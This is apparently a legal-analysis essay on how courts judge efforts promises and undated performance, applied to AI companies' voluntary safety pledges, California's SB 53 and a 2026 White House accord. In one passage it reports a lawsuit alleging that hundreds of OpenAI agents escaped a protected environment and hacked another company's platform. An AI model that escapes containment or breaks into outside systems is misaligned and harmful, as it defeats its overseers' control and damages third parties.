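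Thau's argument is still persuasive for a contract that uses two phrases side by side, because the parties could have used the same phrase twice and didn't. For a promise that stands alone, the label probably matters less than the standard against which the promisor's efforts are measured. Falstaff ignored an offer that would have cost it nothing, which would be hard to defend under any of the phrases in the table. Adams recommends that drafters tie the promise to something a court can check, such as the promisor's past performance, what it said during negotiations, industry practice or its efforts under similar contracts. He also suggests asking how the promisor would have acted if it and the promisee had been a single company. For a public safety pledge, the analogous question is how much research a developer would do if it had to bear all the harm its systems might cause.

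## Hick v. Raymond and Reid: how courts set a time when the contract names none

The efforts cases are about how hard a promisor must work. When a contract names no date, courts imply a reasonable time for performance. The leading English decision on that rule, Hick v. Raymond and Reid (1893), arose from a strike that kept a cargo of grain aboard a ship in London.

### A strike at the docks

Raymond and Reid were consignees, the people due to receive the cargo. They had to unload it and find the labour to do so. The bills of lading, the shipping documents that contained these duties, gave no date for unloading, according to *Hick v Raymond & Reid*, an entry in isurv, a reference service for surveyors. The dockworkers went on strike, unloading stopped until they returned, and Hick, the shipowner, claimed for the delay.

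In *Hick v Raymond and Reid*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to choose between two ways of measuring a reasonable time for unloading. Hick argued for the time it would have taken in ordinary circumstances. The consignees, Raymond and Reid, had taken on the job of finding labour, so he thought they should pay if they couldn't find any. They replied that a reasonable time depended on the actual circumstances, as long as they had not caused the unusual ones.

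Lord Herschell, the Lord Chancellor, found no earlier decision directly on the point. He said there is "no such thing as a reasonable time in the abstract". Even ordinary circumstances differ from port to port and from summer to winter, and bad weather can slow the work for weeks without stopping it. Under Hick's test, a court would have to decide when the weather had become extraordinary and then refuse to allow for any further delay. Herschell expected constant disputes over that. He held that a reasonable time depends on "the circumstances which actually exist", and that consignees who unload with all reasonable speed in those circumstances have done their duty. Hick had to prove that they had taken longer, and he lost.

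Herschell added that a promisor can't rely on circumstances it caused or contributed to. Lord Watson extended the rule beyond shipping to contracts in general. He said a promisor who delays for a long time still keeps an undated promise if the delay had causes beyond its control and it acted neither negligently nor unreasonably.

The decision left Hick with the cost of an idle ship, although the strike was not his fault either. A shipowner can protect itself by writing a number of days into the contract. In *Van Liewen v Hollis Brothers and Co, Ltd, and Others* (1919), however, the Lords held that phrases such as "with all dispatch" require only the speed that is reasonable in the circumstances, unless the contract plainly defines the period. By analogy, promising a safety study "as soon as possible" would commit an AI developer to little more than a promise with no date.

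Mr Justice Blackburn had earlier been stricter about jobs that depend on the promisor alone. He said in *Ford v Cotesworth* (1868) that a promisor free to choose how to do such a job must pay for lateness even if the cause was unforeseen. Howard (1973), who discusses the case in *Open Terms Relating to Time in Contracts for the Sale of Goods*, thinks courts should allow for the unforeseen cause anyway and cites Watson in support. Later courts have followed Watson's rule, but Blackburn's distinction still matters in practice because a company that works with its own staff and equipment has fewer outside causes to blame than a consignee who needs dockworkers.

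### The American rule

For sales of goods, the American rule is section 2-309(1) of the Uniform Commercial Code. The Massachusetts version, the General Court's *Section 2-309*, sets "a reasonable time" for shipment, delivery or any other action under the contract, unless the parties agreed on a time or the Code supplies one. For other contracts, under section 204 of the Restatement (Second), "Supplying an Omitted Essential Term", courts supply a reasonable term when the parties' agreement is definite enough to be a contract but leaves out something essential to their rights and duties.

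Farnsworth, who drafted section 204, called it new, but Speidel (1982), in *Restatement Second*, points out that courts had been filling gaps for decades, and sees the section as part of a move from fixed rules to flexible standards. Samuel Williston, who drafted the first Restatement, had held that parties who left the price for later agreement had no contract. His critic Arthur Corbin thought judges should fill such gaps from the commercial setting if the parties had meant to be bound, and the Code takes much the same approach. In a passage Howard quotes, Corbin conceded that a reasonable time is an indefinite standard on which opinions differ, but he thought it workable in practice.

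A missing date therefore rarely makes a contract unenforceable. In *Patel v. Liebermensch* (2008), the California Supreme Court reversed a lower court's refusal to enforce an option to buy property that did not say when or how the buyer would pay. The supreme court allowed a reasonable time for payment. Judge Duffy could find no standard for the best-efforts clause in *Pinnacle*, but a court can usually estimate how long a job should take.

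Promises only to pay money are an exception. The commentary to New Jersey Courts' *Time of Performance Where Contract Is Silent* (1971), a model instruction for juries, treats an undated promissory note as payable immediately. Commercial Division Blog's *The Law Does Not Imply Reasonable Time for Performance* (2016) reports a similar ruling by a New York appeals court. This is probably because paying a debt takes no preparation.

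### How a court finds the period

Under the Code's official comment, published by the D.C. Council with the District's version, a reasonable time depends on "acceptable commercial conduct" in view of the nature, purpose and circumstances of the act. Howard collects examples from sales cases. One court thought ten days reasonable for a dealer to deliver a car in a colour it had to order from the manufacturer, and another allowed four months for building a piano to special order. Fruit has to arrive before it rots, and fashionable clothes before the fashion changes. If the seller knows that the buyer has to finish a job for someone else by a certain day, Howard would require delivery early enough for the buyer to meet that deadline. Other promises need years, and a New York ruling reproduced in Cetient's *Peaslee v. Press Ass'n Compilers, Inc* allowed the defendant two to four years because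 of the character of its promise.

A court can also compare the promisor with a competent person doing the same job, much as Brieant compared Falstaff with a prudent brewer. isurv's *Charnock v Liverpool Corp* describes a 1968 case in which a garage took eight weeks to finish a repair that a competent mechanic could have done in five. The English Court of Appeal held that five weeks was reasonable, and the car's owner recovered the cost of hiring another car for the extra three weeks.

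Courts also consider what the parties expected when they signed. Under the New Jersey instruction, jurors decide what time the parties intended, given the subject of the contract, the surrounding circumstances and what the parties had in mind when they made it. Evidence of that intent can come from outside the document. In *Steinman v. Olafson* (1955), excerpted on Leagle, a New York appeal court held that the trial judge should have let the defendant testify about conversations before the signing.

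Trade practice works differently under the Code. If an industry has a customary delivery time, or two companies have always delivered to each other within a week, the comment treats that time as agreed, so the court does not need to ask what would be reasonable.

Howard argues that when the promisor can't finish without the promisee's help, the law implies a promise by each side to do its own part with reasonable diligence, not a promise to finish within a reasonable time. The court then judges effort rather than time taken. Best efforts and reasonable time also applied together in *Monkland v Jack Barclay* (1951), which Howard describes. A car dealer had promised its "best endeavours" to deliver a new car at the estimated time, but nobody had filled in the date. The court read the clause as a promise of best endeavours to deliver within a reasonable time. The manufacturer then refused to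 supply cars to the dealer unless customers promised not to resell them, and this customer would not sign. The court found no breach because the dealer had tried to get the car and a reasonable time had not run out when the customer sued.

In American trials, the jury usually decides how long was reasonable. According to the commentary to the New Jersey instruction, the judge decides when nobody disputes the facts and they support only one conclusion.

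### Expectations at signing or the benefit of hindsight

The New Jersey instruction is based mainly on the circumstances on the day of signing, while Herschell's test includes everything that happened afterwards. The English court in *Astea (UK) Ltd v Time Group Ltd* (2003) took Herschell's approach further. Judge Richard Seymour described a reasonable time as a broad question that a court answers with hindsight, using all the circumstances known by the time one side says the period has run out. His examples were any estimate the promisor gave, whether and why the promisor exceeded it, whether the promisee or anyone else had to help, and what exactly caused the delay.

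In July 2000, Astea agreed to supply and install call-centre software for Time, a computer maker. CMS's *Clarification on what constitutes 'Reasonable time' for performance* explains that Time refused to pay because Astea had not finished by 6 March 2001, a date the contract did not contain. Time had to prove that a reasonable period had expired by that date, and it failed. In hindsight, Time would not have been ready to accept the software before October 2001. Seymour also gave weight to Astea's helpful attitude and to how competently it had put resources into the project.

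The two approaches can give different answers. Suppose two companies agree on a study, set no date, and both expect it to take a year. If a flood then closes the laboratory for six months, a court that looks only at expectations would still allow a year, while Herschell would give more time because of the flood. If instead a new instrument lets any competent laboratory finish the study in two months, the actual circumstances arguably justify requiring a faster result than anyone expected at signing. An undated promise of AI safety research could raise this problem, since research methods in the field change quickly.

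Courts can combine the two approaches, using the parties' expectations for a first estimate and later events to explain why the work took longer. Hindsight is useful where the job was hard to predict, but it also gives a promisor time to collect excuses. Herschell's condition that the promisor must not have contributed to the delay and Watson's requirement of reasonable conduct both limit those excuses.

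Conventus Law (2018) describes how a Scottish court applied *Hick* to a debt agreement in *Burnside v Promontoria* (2017). A bank had agreed to arrange the sale of a property developer's 26 properties and use the proceeds to pay off his loan. Several years later the properties were still unsold, and the company that had taken over the bank's rights demanded repayment. The court held that the agreement contained an implied duty to sell within a reasonable time. Nothing in it suggested that the lender could take as long as it liked. The lender pointed to a clause stating that the document was the entire agreement, but the court held that the implied term was already part of that agreement.

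### Five months to move a heap of mine waste

In *Excelsior Mining Company v. Willson*, an Arkansas case about a contract made in January 1943, the court used the parties' expectations as its test. Excelsior's mine produced chats, a gravel-like waste that road builders could use. Excelsior agreed to sell Willson up to 1,200 tons from its stockpile for 35 cents a ton, with Willson paying for loading and haulage. The contract set no date for removing the chats. Excelsior's income from the deal depended on Willson's sales, because his buyers would pay a bank, which would send Excelsior its 35 cents a ton and give Willson the rest.

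*Excelsior Mining Company v. Willson* (Holt, 1944) records that over the next five months Willson tried to sell the chats only to the state highway department, for $1.75 a ton, with help from an associate who negotiated for about 90 days. He did not move any of the chats. The department would accept only clean chats, but Willson had not arranged to screen them. Under questioning he agreed that he had "all to gain and nothing to lose" and said he had given no thought to how much longer the company should wait.

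Meanwhile the mine was producing about 450 more tons a month, and the heap was getting in the way. Excelsior's president, Doyle Palmer, testified that Willson had assured him he could begin within two weeks. Excelsior eventually spent about $700 on screening machinery and itself sold 650 tons to the highway department. Willson sued in June, claiming a lost profit of $1 a ton. Even at his own asking price that figure looks too high, because after paying Excelsior 35 cents a ton and spending 75 to 80 cents on screening, he would have had 60 to 65 cents left to cover loading and haulage.

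The trial court awarded him $150, but the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the award and dismissed the case. Holt wrote that a reasonable time depends on the parties' intention, the facts surrounding the contract and "what was contemplated by the parties at the time". He said that Willson had exceeded a reasonable time but did not say on which day it ran out.

Palmer's evidence about the two weeks fits that test. So does the payment arrangement, since a company that earns nothing until the buyer resells is unlikely to have agreed to wait indefinitely. But Holt relied at least as much on what happened later, including the growing heap and Willson's failure to look for other customers. Herschell's test would probably have led to the same result, because no strike or flood kept Willson from moving the chats and screening machinery was available to anyone willing to pay for it.

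The highway department used chats mostly in the warm months, so much of Willson's delay fell in the slow season. This was a fair point in his favor, which Holt mentioned but did not weigh. Five months might have been reasonable if Willson had spent the winter arranging to screen the chats and looking for other buyers, so his inactivity hurt his case more than the length of the delay.

### Setting a date by notice

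A promisee often can't tell whether a court would find that the reasonable time is over. English law lets the promisee reduce this uncertainty by naming a date. In *Charles Rickards Ltd v Oppenheim* (1950), the owner of a Rolls-Royce chassis had ordered a body for it by a fixed date. The builders missed the date, and he kept pressing them for delivery instead of cancelling. He then gave notice that he would cancel unless he had the finished car within four weeks. They missed that date too, later tried to deliver the car, and sued when he refused it.

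The Court of Appeal held that the owner could cancel. Lord Justice Denning thought that by leading the builders to believe he would still accept the car, the owner had lost the right to rely on the original date. But it would have been unreasonable if his patience had prevented him from ever insisting on quick delivery again. He could give reasonable notice making time "of the essence", which meant he could end the contract if the builders missed the new date. The court judges whether the notice was reasonable as of the day the promisee gives it, so a late promisor cannot use later events to show that the notice was too short.

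isurv's *Charles Rickards Ltd v Oppenheim* adds that Denning appeared to accept Watson's rule from *Hick*. Alexi's *The court's decision on the issue of time* quotes a later judicial explanation of what a notice does. It is evidence that the promisee thinks a reasonable time has already passed, and evidence of the date by which it now thinks performance would be reasonable. The promisee can't choose an impossibly early date as a punishment for earlier delay.

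Ending a contract for delay is risky without a notice. According to CMS, Seymour said in *Astea* that even if the software had been late, Time could have ended the contract only if the delay deprived it of substantially the whole benefit of the contract. Otherwise, Time could have claimed only damages. SCL's *Do Your Contracts Need Rebooting?* reports that the Court of Appeal took the same view in *Peregrine v Steria* (2005), another software dispute.

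American courts have differed on whether a promisee must give notice before claiming a breach. In *Abbey v. Mace* (Counsel Stack), a New York case of 1892, the court rejected the defendants' argument that they could not be in breach of an undated contract until the other side set a deadline. They had a duty to perform within a reasonable time, whether or not anyone reminded them. The Code gives the promisor more protection in sales of goods. Under its comment, good faith requires reasonable notification before one side treats the contract as breached because a reasonable time has expired. If both sides let the time pass in silence, a court may treat their conduct as extending it. Willson, who alleged that Excelsior sold the chats to his intended customer without notice, would have had a better argument under the Code.

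Under the comment, a promisee who proposes a date also need not guess exactly what a court would later find reasonable. If the other side doesn't reply to the proposal, its silence counts as acceptance. If it objects, the two can negotiate, and the promisee may demand assurance that the promise will be kept. A flat breach occurs only if one side insists on undue delay or rejects a reasonable proposal.

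A reader of an AI developer's pledge has no legal power to serve such a notice, but the method could still be useful outside court. A critic could propose a date for a promised report and ask the company to accept it or suggest another. If the company did neither, it would find it harder to argue later that it had been working to a different reasonable timetable.

### Duties with no end date

Some contracts call for repeated performance without saying when it ends. Chest of Books' *Offers And Agreements Indefinite As To Time*, a treatise excerpt, lists several possible readings of an undated promise. The promisor may have to begin within a reasonable time, continue for a reasonable time, or perform forever. The parties may also have meant to continue only as long as both wished.

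Section 2-309(2) of the Code determines which of these readings applies to sales contracts that provide for "successive performances". Such a contract lasts for a reasonable time, but either side may end it at any time unless they have agreed otherwise. Under section 2-309(3), the side that ends the contract must give the other reasonable notification, unless the contract ends on an event they agreed in advance. The parties can agree to do without notice, but not if the result would be unconscionable (grossly unfair). According to the comment, notice should give the other party time to find a substitute. If the parties have dealt with each other for years, the reasonable time can continue until one of them gives notice.

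English judges once tended to treat an agreement without an end date as perpetual. In a nineteenth-century railway case, Lord Selborne said that anyone who claimed otherwise generally had to prove it. Howard prefers the approach of Mr Justice McNair in *Martin-Baker* (1955), who saw no reason to presume that commercial contracts last for ever. McNair gave the example of a contract to sell a hundred tons of coal a month at a fixed price, which he thought either side could end on reasonable notice.

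In March 2026 the Privy Council, the highest court of appeal for the Bahamas, ruled on how much notice was reasonable for ending a beer distribution contract. Burns House, a drinks distributor, had sold Budweiser in the Bahamas since 1975 under an oral agreement. In August 2015 the brewer gave it three months' notice, later extended to just over three and a half months. Burns House argued for three and a half years, about a month for each year of the relationship, and stopped paying its invoices. The trial judge found that 15 months was reasonable.

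Hodge (2026), in *Anheuser-Busch International Inc and another v Commonwealth Brewery Ltd (The Bahamas)*, upheld the shorter period. He reasoned that whether a contract requires notice depends on the circumstances at signing, but the length of that notice depends on the circumstances when one side gives it. The purpose of notice is to let the parties wind up their dealings in an orderly way and give the recipient a chance to make substantial progress towards other arrangements. The trial judge's main mistake was basing the period on how long Burns House's profits took to recover.

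The most important factor was how important the business was to the distributor. The brewer's products brought in less than 10% of Burns House's turnover, and Burns House was free to sell competing beers. A recipient's heavy spending shortly before the notice can also lengthen the period if the spending was specifically for the relationship. In *Decro-Wall* (1971), which Hodge cited on this point, a distributor of decorative tiles had invested effort and money that would not really benefit it for a considerable time. The court held that it was entitled to 12 months' notice, although the agreement had lasted only three years. Burns House had improved its refrigerated warehouse, but it also stored other companies' drinks there.

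Hodge thought the distributor's continuing duty of effort was a strong reason to keep notice periods short. During the notice period, Burns House still had to promote Budweiser while preparing to replace it. The longer the period, the harder it would be for Burns House to keep working properly for a brewer it was about to lose, and the brewer could not be sure that a distributor with rival products would try.

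OpenAI's charter pledge to do the research required to make AGI safe fits these rules only loosely. The pledge has a natural end, when the required research is complete, so a critic could argue by analogy that OpenAI can't end it early by giving notice. OpenAI could answer that the pledge resembles McNair's coal contract, because nobody knows how many years the research will take. Even then, it would have to give people who had planned around the pledge, such as outside researchers who depended on OpenAI's support, enough notice to adjust.

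### When the claim arises

If a contract names no date, the promisee can sue once the reasonable time for performance has run out. The limitation period, which is the time allowed for filing a lawsuit, also starts then. Courts therefore sometimes have to estimate, many years later, when an undated duty was due.

In February 1945 the painter Gerald Brockhurst orally agreed to paint Clendenin Ryan, his wife and their three children for $28,000. He finished the portraits of the wife and daughter by August 1946, and Ryan paid $11,000 for them. The family often cancelled sittings and last sat for him that September. Brockhurst sued on 24 June 1954 for the remaining $17,000. New York allowed six years to sue, so his claim would fail if it had arisen before 24 June 1948.

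Ryan had failed to sit and to bring his sons, and he was therefore better off if this breach had happened early. In *Brockhurst v. Ryan*, Geller (1955) said that staying away beyond a reasonable time would amount to repudiation, a clear sign that Ryan would not perform, and that Brockhurst's claim would arise then. But Geller could not find that this point had come by June 1948. The parties had treated the work with "unhurried leisure". At a cocktail party in spring 1947, Ryan had asked when they would get back to the portraits, and Brockhurst had told him to name a date. Ryan never said that he would not sit again.

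Geller admitted that, looking back, one might conclude that Ryan had given up soon after September 1946. But he thought it unfair to judge Brockhurst by what became clear only later, so he would not use Ryan's later absence to show that Brockhurst should have sued sooner. Seymour used hindsight differently in *Astea*, relying on later facts to explain why the work had taken so long.

Geller's finding that a reasonable time had not expired after 40 months looks generous given another part of his opinion. Ryan had also argued that the oral contract was unenforceable because nobody could perform it within a year. Geller rejected this, finding that Brockhurst painted as many as 30 portraits a year and that both sides expected him to finish all five within a relatively short time. The two findings are compatible if the family's cancellations extended the period, and it would have been strange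 to let Ryan benefit from delays he had caused. Geller awarded Brockhurst $10,976, the price of two portraits less the $24 it would have cost to finish them. He allowed nothing for the youngest son's portrait, because the boy had grown too old for the unfinished picture and the parties had abandoned it.

An appeal court adopted Geller's rule in Go Syfert's *Lituchy v. Guinan Lithographic Co* (1977). An employee had given his company's owner money for equipment in return for 20% of two businesses. He received his share of one in November 1970 but never received his share of the other, and he sued almost exactly six years later. The court held that a trial was needed to decide when the reasonable time had ended.

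A New York gallery that had waited 13 years for a photograph lost its case under a similar rule. In August 1990 the Mary Boone Gallery paid Annie Leibovitz $197,000 in advance for five portraits. She delivered four within about a month, but the fifth subject was ill on the day of the shoot and later died. The gallery said that Leibovitz had promised to photograph Boone and her son instead, and had cancelled seven appointments in the eighteen months before it sued in October 2003.

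Fried (2004), in *Boone Associates, L.P. v Leibovitz*, dismissed the case without a trial. The gallery had stressed that it paid in advance to get the pictures promptly. Fried concluded from this, and from the quick delivery of the first four, that the fifth was due by early autumn 1990, so the gallery's right to sue had expired in 1996. The Appellate Division, First Department, in *Boone Assoc., L.P. v Leibovitz* (2004), agreed, holding that the fifth picture was due by the end of 1990 at the latest.

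Friendly messages from Leibovitz's agency did not save the gallery's claim, even though an agent wrote in 2001 that he understood the gallery was owed a portrait. New York law required a written acknowledgment signed by the person who owed the obligation, and the judges treated the messages as offers of courtesy or compromise. Polite contact had helped Brockhurst because it took place while the reasonable time was still running, but the gallery had no evidence of any contact between the breach and 1996.

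The argument that best proves breach can therefore also show that the claimant sued too late. The gallery needed a short reasonable time to show that Leibovitz was late, but a short period also meant that it should have sued in the 1990s. A critic suing over an old, undated, legally binding AI pledge would face the same problem. The earlier the critic said the promised work should have been finished, the more likely a court would be to hold that the time for suing had passed, even if the company had spent the years since assuring people that the work was continuing.

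## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026: public promises without dates

Unlike the brewers, publishers and painters in the court cases, who had contracts with people who could sue them, AI developers made their best-known joint safety promises by announcing them at the White House. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments on testing, security and public reporting, none of which had a deadline. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a much shorter document with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also set no deadlines.

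### Checkable acts and open duties

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* has a version for the companies that joined in September 2023. Four of the eight commitments in that version include both acts that an outsider could check and duties with no obvious end.

| Commitment | Acts someone could check | Open duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | Test each major public release, with help from outside experts | Advance research in AI safety |
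| 2. Information sharing | Establish or join a forum for shared standards | "Work toward" sharing information on risks |
| 3. Security of unreleased models | Limit access to staff who need it, and run an insider-threat programme | Keep the models in an "appropriately secure" environment |
| 4. Reports of flaws by outsiders | Offer bounties, contests or prizes | None |
| 5. Marking AI-generated content | Develop a watermark or similar mark, and a tool to detect the company's own content | Work with industry "as appropriate" on a common framework |
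| 6. Public reporting | Publish a report on each significant new public release | None |
| 7. Research on societal risks | None | Prioritise the research, and empower trust and safety teams |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | None | Support research on problems such as climate change and cancer |

Some of the checkable acts have a timetable built in. For example, a company owes a report each time it releases a significant new model. The timing of the watermarking pledge is harder to determine. The companies agreed to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, but only for systems they introduce after the watermarking system exists. Read literally, the pledge would never require a company to mark anything if it never finished its watermarking system. If the pledge were a contract, a court could close this loophole by implying a reasonable time for developing the system.

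The seventh commitment is the hardest to measure. Under the heading "Prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems", the companies "commit generally" to advancing AI safety research and several other goods. The text gives no amount and no end point. But "prioritize" still has some content, because giving one thing priority means ranking it above something else. A critic could compare a developer's research on societal risks with work it plainly treated as urgent, such as training its next model, just as the Delaware courts measured J&J's efforts against its own priority project, Velys. The developer would answer that J&J's contract defined its standard in detail, while "commit generally" suggests something much looser. That is a fair answer about how much research is owed, but it would not help a company that did almost none.

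It is also unclear which models the commitments cover. The July version applied to models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, which it illustrated with GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version covers models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model. Under the July wording, a developer that stayed behind its rivals might never have released a covered model. The September wording covers each new flagship but leaves out smaller, cheaper models, even if far more people use them.

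Finally, the companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Because the pledge ends with a specific event, a company would find it hard to argue that it could stop at any time by giving reasonable notice. But the clause doesn't specify whose regulations count. A company might argue that the European Union's AI law, passed since the pledge, or an American state law has already replaced some of the eight commitments. A critic would answer that the companies made the pledges to the American government, and that no federal law covers most of these subjects.

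### Is there a promisee?

Anyone suing on the 2023 commitments as a contract would have to identify the promisee. The text describes commitments "that companies are making" but names no addressee. The federal government is the best candidate, since the White House obtained the pledges and announced them. The right to sue would then normally belong to the government, and a member of the public would have to show that the government and the companies meant to give the public its own right to sue. The government has shown little interest in enforcing the commitments. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that the commitments were never undone.

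Consideration is a bigger obstacle. The text doesn't record anything that the government gave in exchange, such as money, a purchase or protection from lawsuits. The companies gained good publicity, but a benefit that merely follows from a promise is not something the parties bargained for. A claimant would struggle to argue that the government held back from regulation in return, because the administration announced at the same time that it was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation. The text also gives little support for the argument that each company promised in return for the others' promises. It does not make any company's commitment depend on its rivals keeping theirs, and it describes the duties as varying with each company's role.

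Promissory estoppel could help only someone who relied on a pledge and was harmed as a result. The strongest claimant would probably be a business customer. A hospital might, for example, choose one developer's model over a rival's because the developer had promised outside testing before release. If the developer skipped the tests and the hospital lost money through a flaw that testing would have found, the hospital could prove both its reliance and the amount of its loss. But the hospital would have a written contract with the developer, which might well exclude earlier promises, as the final contract did in the dispute over Zimmer Biomet's sales staff.

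Ordinary contracts are voluntary too, so the label "voluntary" does not determine whether the commitments are legally binding. Under section 21 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, people can make a contract without intending legal consequences, but there may be no contract if they show that they intend a promise not to affect their legal relations. The companies called their commitments voluntary and expected regulation to replace them, so a judge would probably conclude that they had not meant to take on a legal duty in the meantime.

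### Broken promises as deception

A regulator would not need a contract to enforce the pledges. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary published four days after the July announcement, argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can enforce them under its power to act against false or misleading statements. The states have almost identical powers. A company that breaks a promise it made to consumers in a blog post or a public forum can face a deception claim, whether or not anyone gave something in return.

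The commentary's main precedents come from privacy law. Safe Harbor, a voluntary programme that American companies used to join, set rules for handling Europeans' personal data. The FTC brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow those rules, and in 2014 it approved settlements with 14 of them. The agency judges a statement by the overall impression it would leave on a reasonable consumer. This test helps critics of weakly worded pledges, because an ordinary reader may take "prioritize research" more seriously than a contracts lawyer would.

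Safe Harbor is an imperfect match, though, because those companies had falsely claimed that they already complied. Much of the 2023 text describes what companies will work towards, and failing to get there doesn't show that they misled anyone at the start. The commentary concedes that many of the commitments are vague or refer to future actions, and identifies testing and public reporting as the ones the FTC could enforce straight away. Most of the agency's privacy cases also ended in settlements, so judges have examined the theory less often than the number of cases suggests. A developer would probably be most exposed if it later announced that it had kept all eight commitments, because that would be a claim about the present that the FTC could check.

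Four nonprofit groups have tried another kind of consumer law, California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They sued five AI developers in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to try to block their development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The claimants were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The defendants were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

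The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with an incident in July 2026. It alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a protected environment and hacked another company's online platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. It goes on to allege that:

- the companies don't fully understand their most advanced systems and know that these do not consistently act as intended
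- they know of no reliable way to control the systems and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm
- the systems are already breaking the law and causing harm without human direction
- the risks will grow as the companies make the systems more capable.

The complaint's introduction quotes the companies' leaders at length, mainly for their warnings. For example, it cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The claimants use such remarks as evidence that the companies know the danger, not that they broke a promise. A ruling on whether it is unfair to build such systems at all might therefore do little to clarify what a company owes after pledging to research their safety.

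The claimants want an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, so they do not have to put a price on the missing safety. But they must still show a loss. Since 2004 California has required private claimants under this law to have lost money or property themselves, which would also be an obstacle for an ordinary reader who sued over a broken safety pledge.

### California's law on published frameworks

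California has made some safety promises enforceable by statute. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must comply with it. If a developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, without having to prove consideration, reliance or measurable loss.

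Under SB 53, a large enough developer must now keep the promises in its own published framework. The law does not turn every blog post or White House pledge into a legal duty, and it leaves developers to write much of the standard themselves. The attorney general would have something definite to enforce if a framework promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, but a promise of "appropriate" research would raise the same problem as an undefined efforts clause. The law could even discourage precise promises, because a company that publishes a numerical target can be fined for missing it.

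A company might argue that SB 53 is the kind of regulation that ends the 2023 commitments. The argument has some force for the security of unreleased models, since SB 53 requires companies' frameworks to cover that subject. It is weak for research on bias and privacy, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues compared the 2023 commitments with what companies had done, which did not require deciding whether the commitments were binding. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using words from the text, and scored each of the 16 companies one or zero on every indicator. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, leaving out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company scored one if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

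OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The average was 54% in the paper and 52% in the abstract on the conference's website. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher. Apple had had about five months since signing, and the first group had had more than seventeen.

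The companies did worst on the commitment to secure model weights, with an average score of 17%. Model weights are the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The other five were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

These zeros are weak evidence of a broken promise. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Only the sixth commitment, on reporting, required the companies to publish anything about their conduct. Some of the zeros also went to companies that mostly don't develop their own models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems but defend their method, partly by arguing that companies control what they disclose and could usually say more without harming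 themselves.

A company that publishes no evidence scores lower under the rubric, but in a lawsuit the lack of published evidence would not be enough to prove a breach. The claimant could still make the company hand over internal documents and question its staff under oath, as Bloor's lawyers did with Falstaff's executives, so secrecy would protect the company only until the judge ordered disclosure.

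The bigger difference is that the rubric measures whether a company did something, while courts in the efforts cases compare how much it did with how much it could have done. One indicator is whether a company advances AI safety research, so a developer could score 1 with a handful of safety researchers or several hundred. Falstaff would have scored well on such a test because it never stopped selling Ballantine. A judge would want to know the developer's resources, what it spent on comparable work, and which affordable steps it passed over and why.

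The indicators for the seventh commitment also omit its most demanding requirement, that companies *prioritise* research on societal risks. They cover whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The omission is reasonable, because the researchers had only public documents to work with and priority is hard to see from outside. But a developer could get full marks while giving research on societal risks only the resources left over from its commercial projects, which is the kind of neglect an efforts clause is meant to prevent.

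The rubric also doesn't separate what a company did because of its pledge from what it would have done anyway. Some of the commitments described practices that were already common in 2023. This distinction doesn't affect breach, since a promisor that performs for its own reasons has still performed, but it matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether such pledges are worth obtaining. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did about each part, and that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show its completion. Judge Duffy had asked for much the same thing in *Pinnacle* when he refused to enforce a best-efforts promise that lacked clear guidelines.

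### The Accord of September 2026

The 2026 Accord followed a summer in which several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the people who signed it with Trump: Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Amodei for Anthropic. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the first group in 2023, did not sign.

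The text, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", calls for four layers of controls and audits at companies that train and deploy frontier models. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its main duties. Each company must "implement robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models" (alignment is roughly whether a model does what its developers intend). It must also "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems, "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" for a separate assessment, and have an "independent committee of the board of directors" oversee the whole arrangement.

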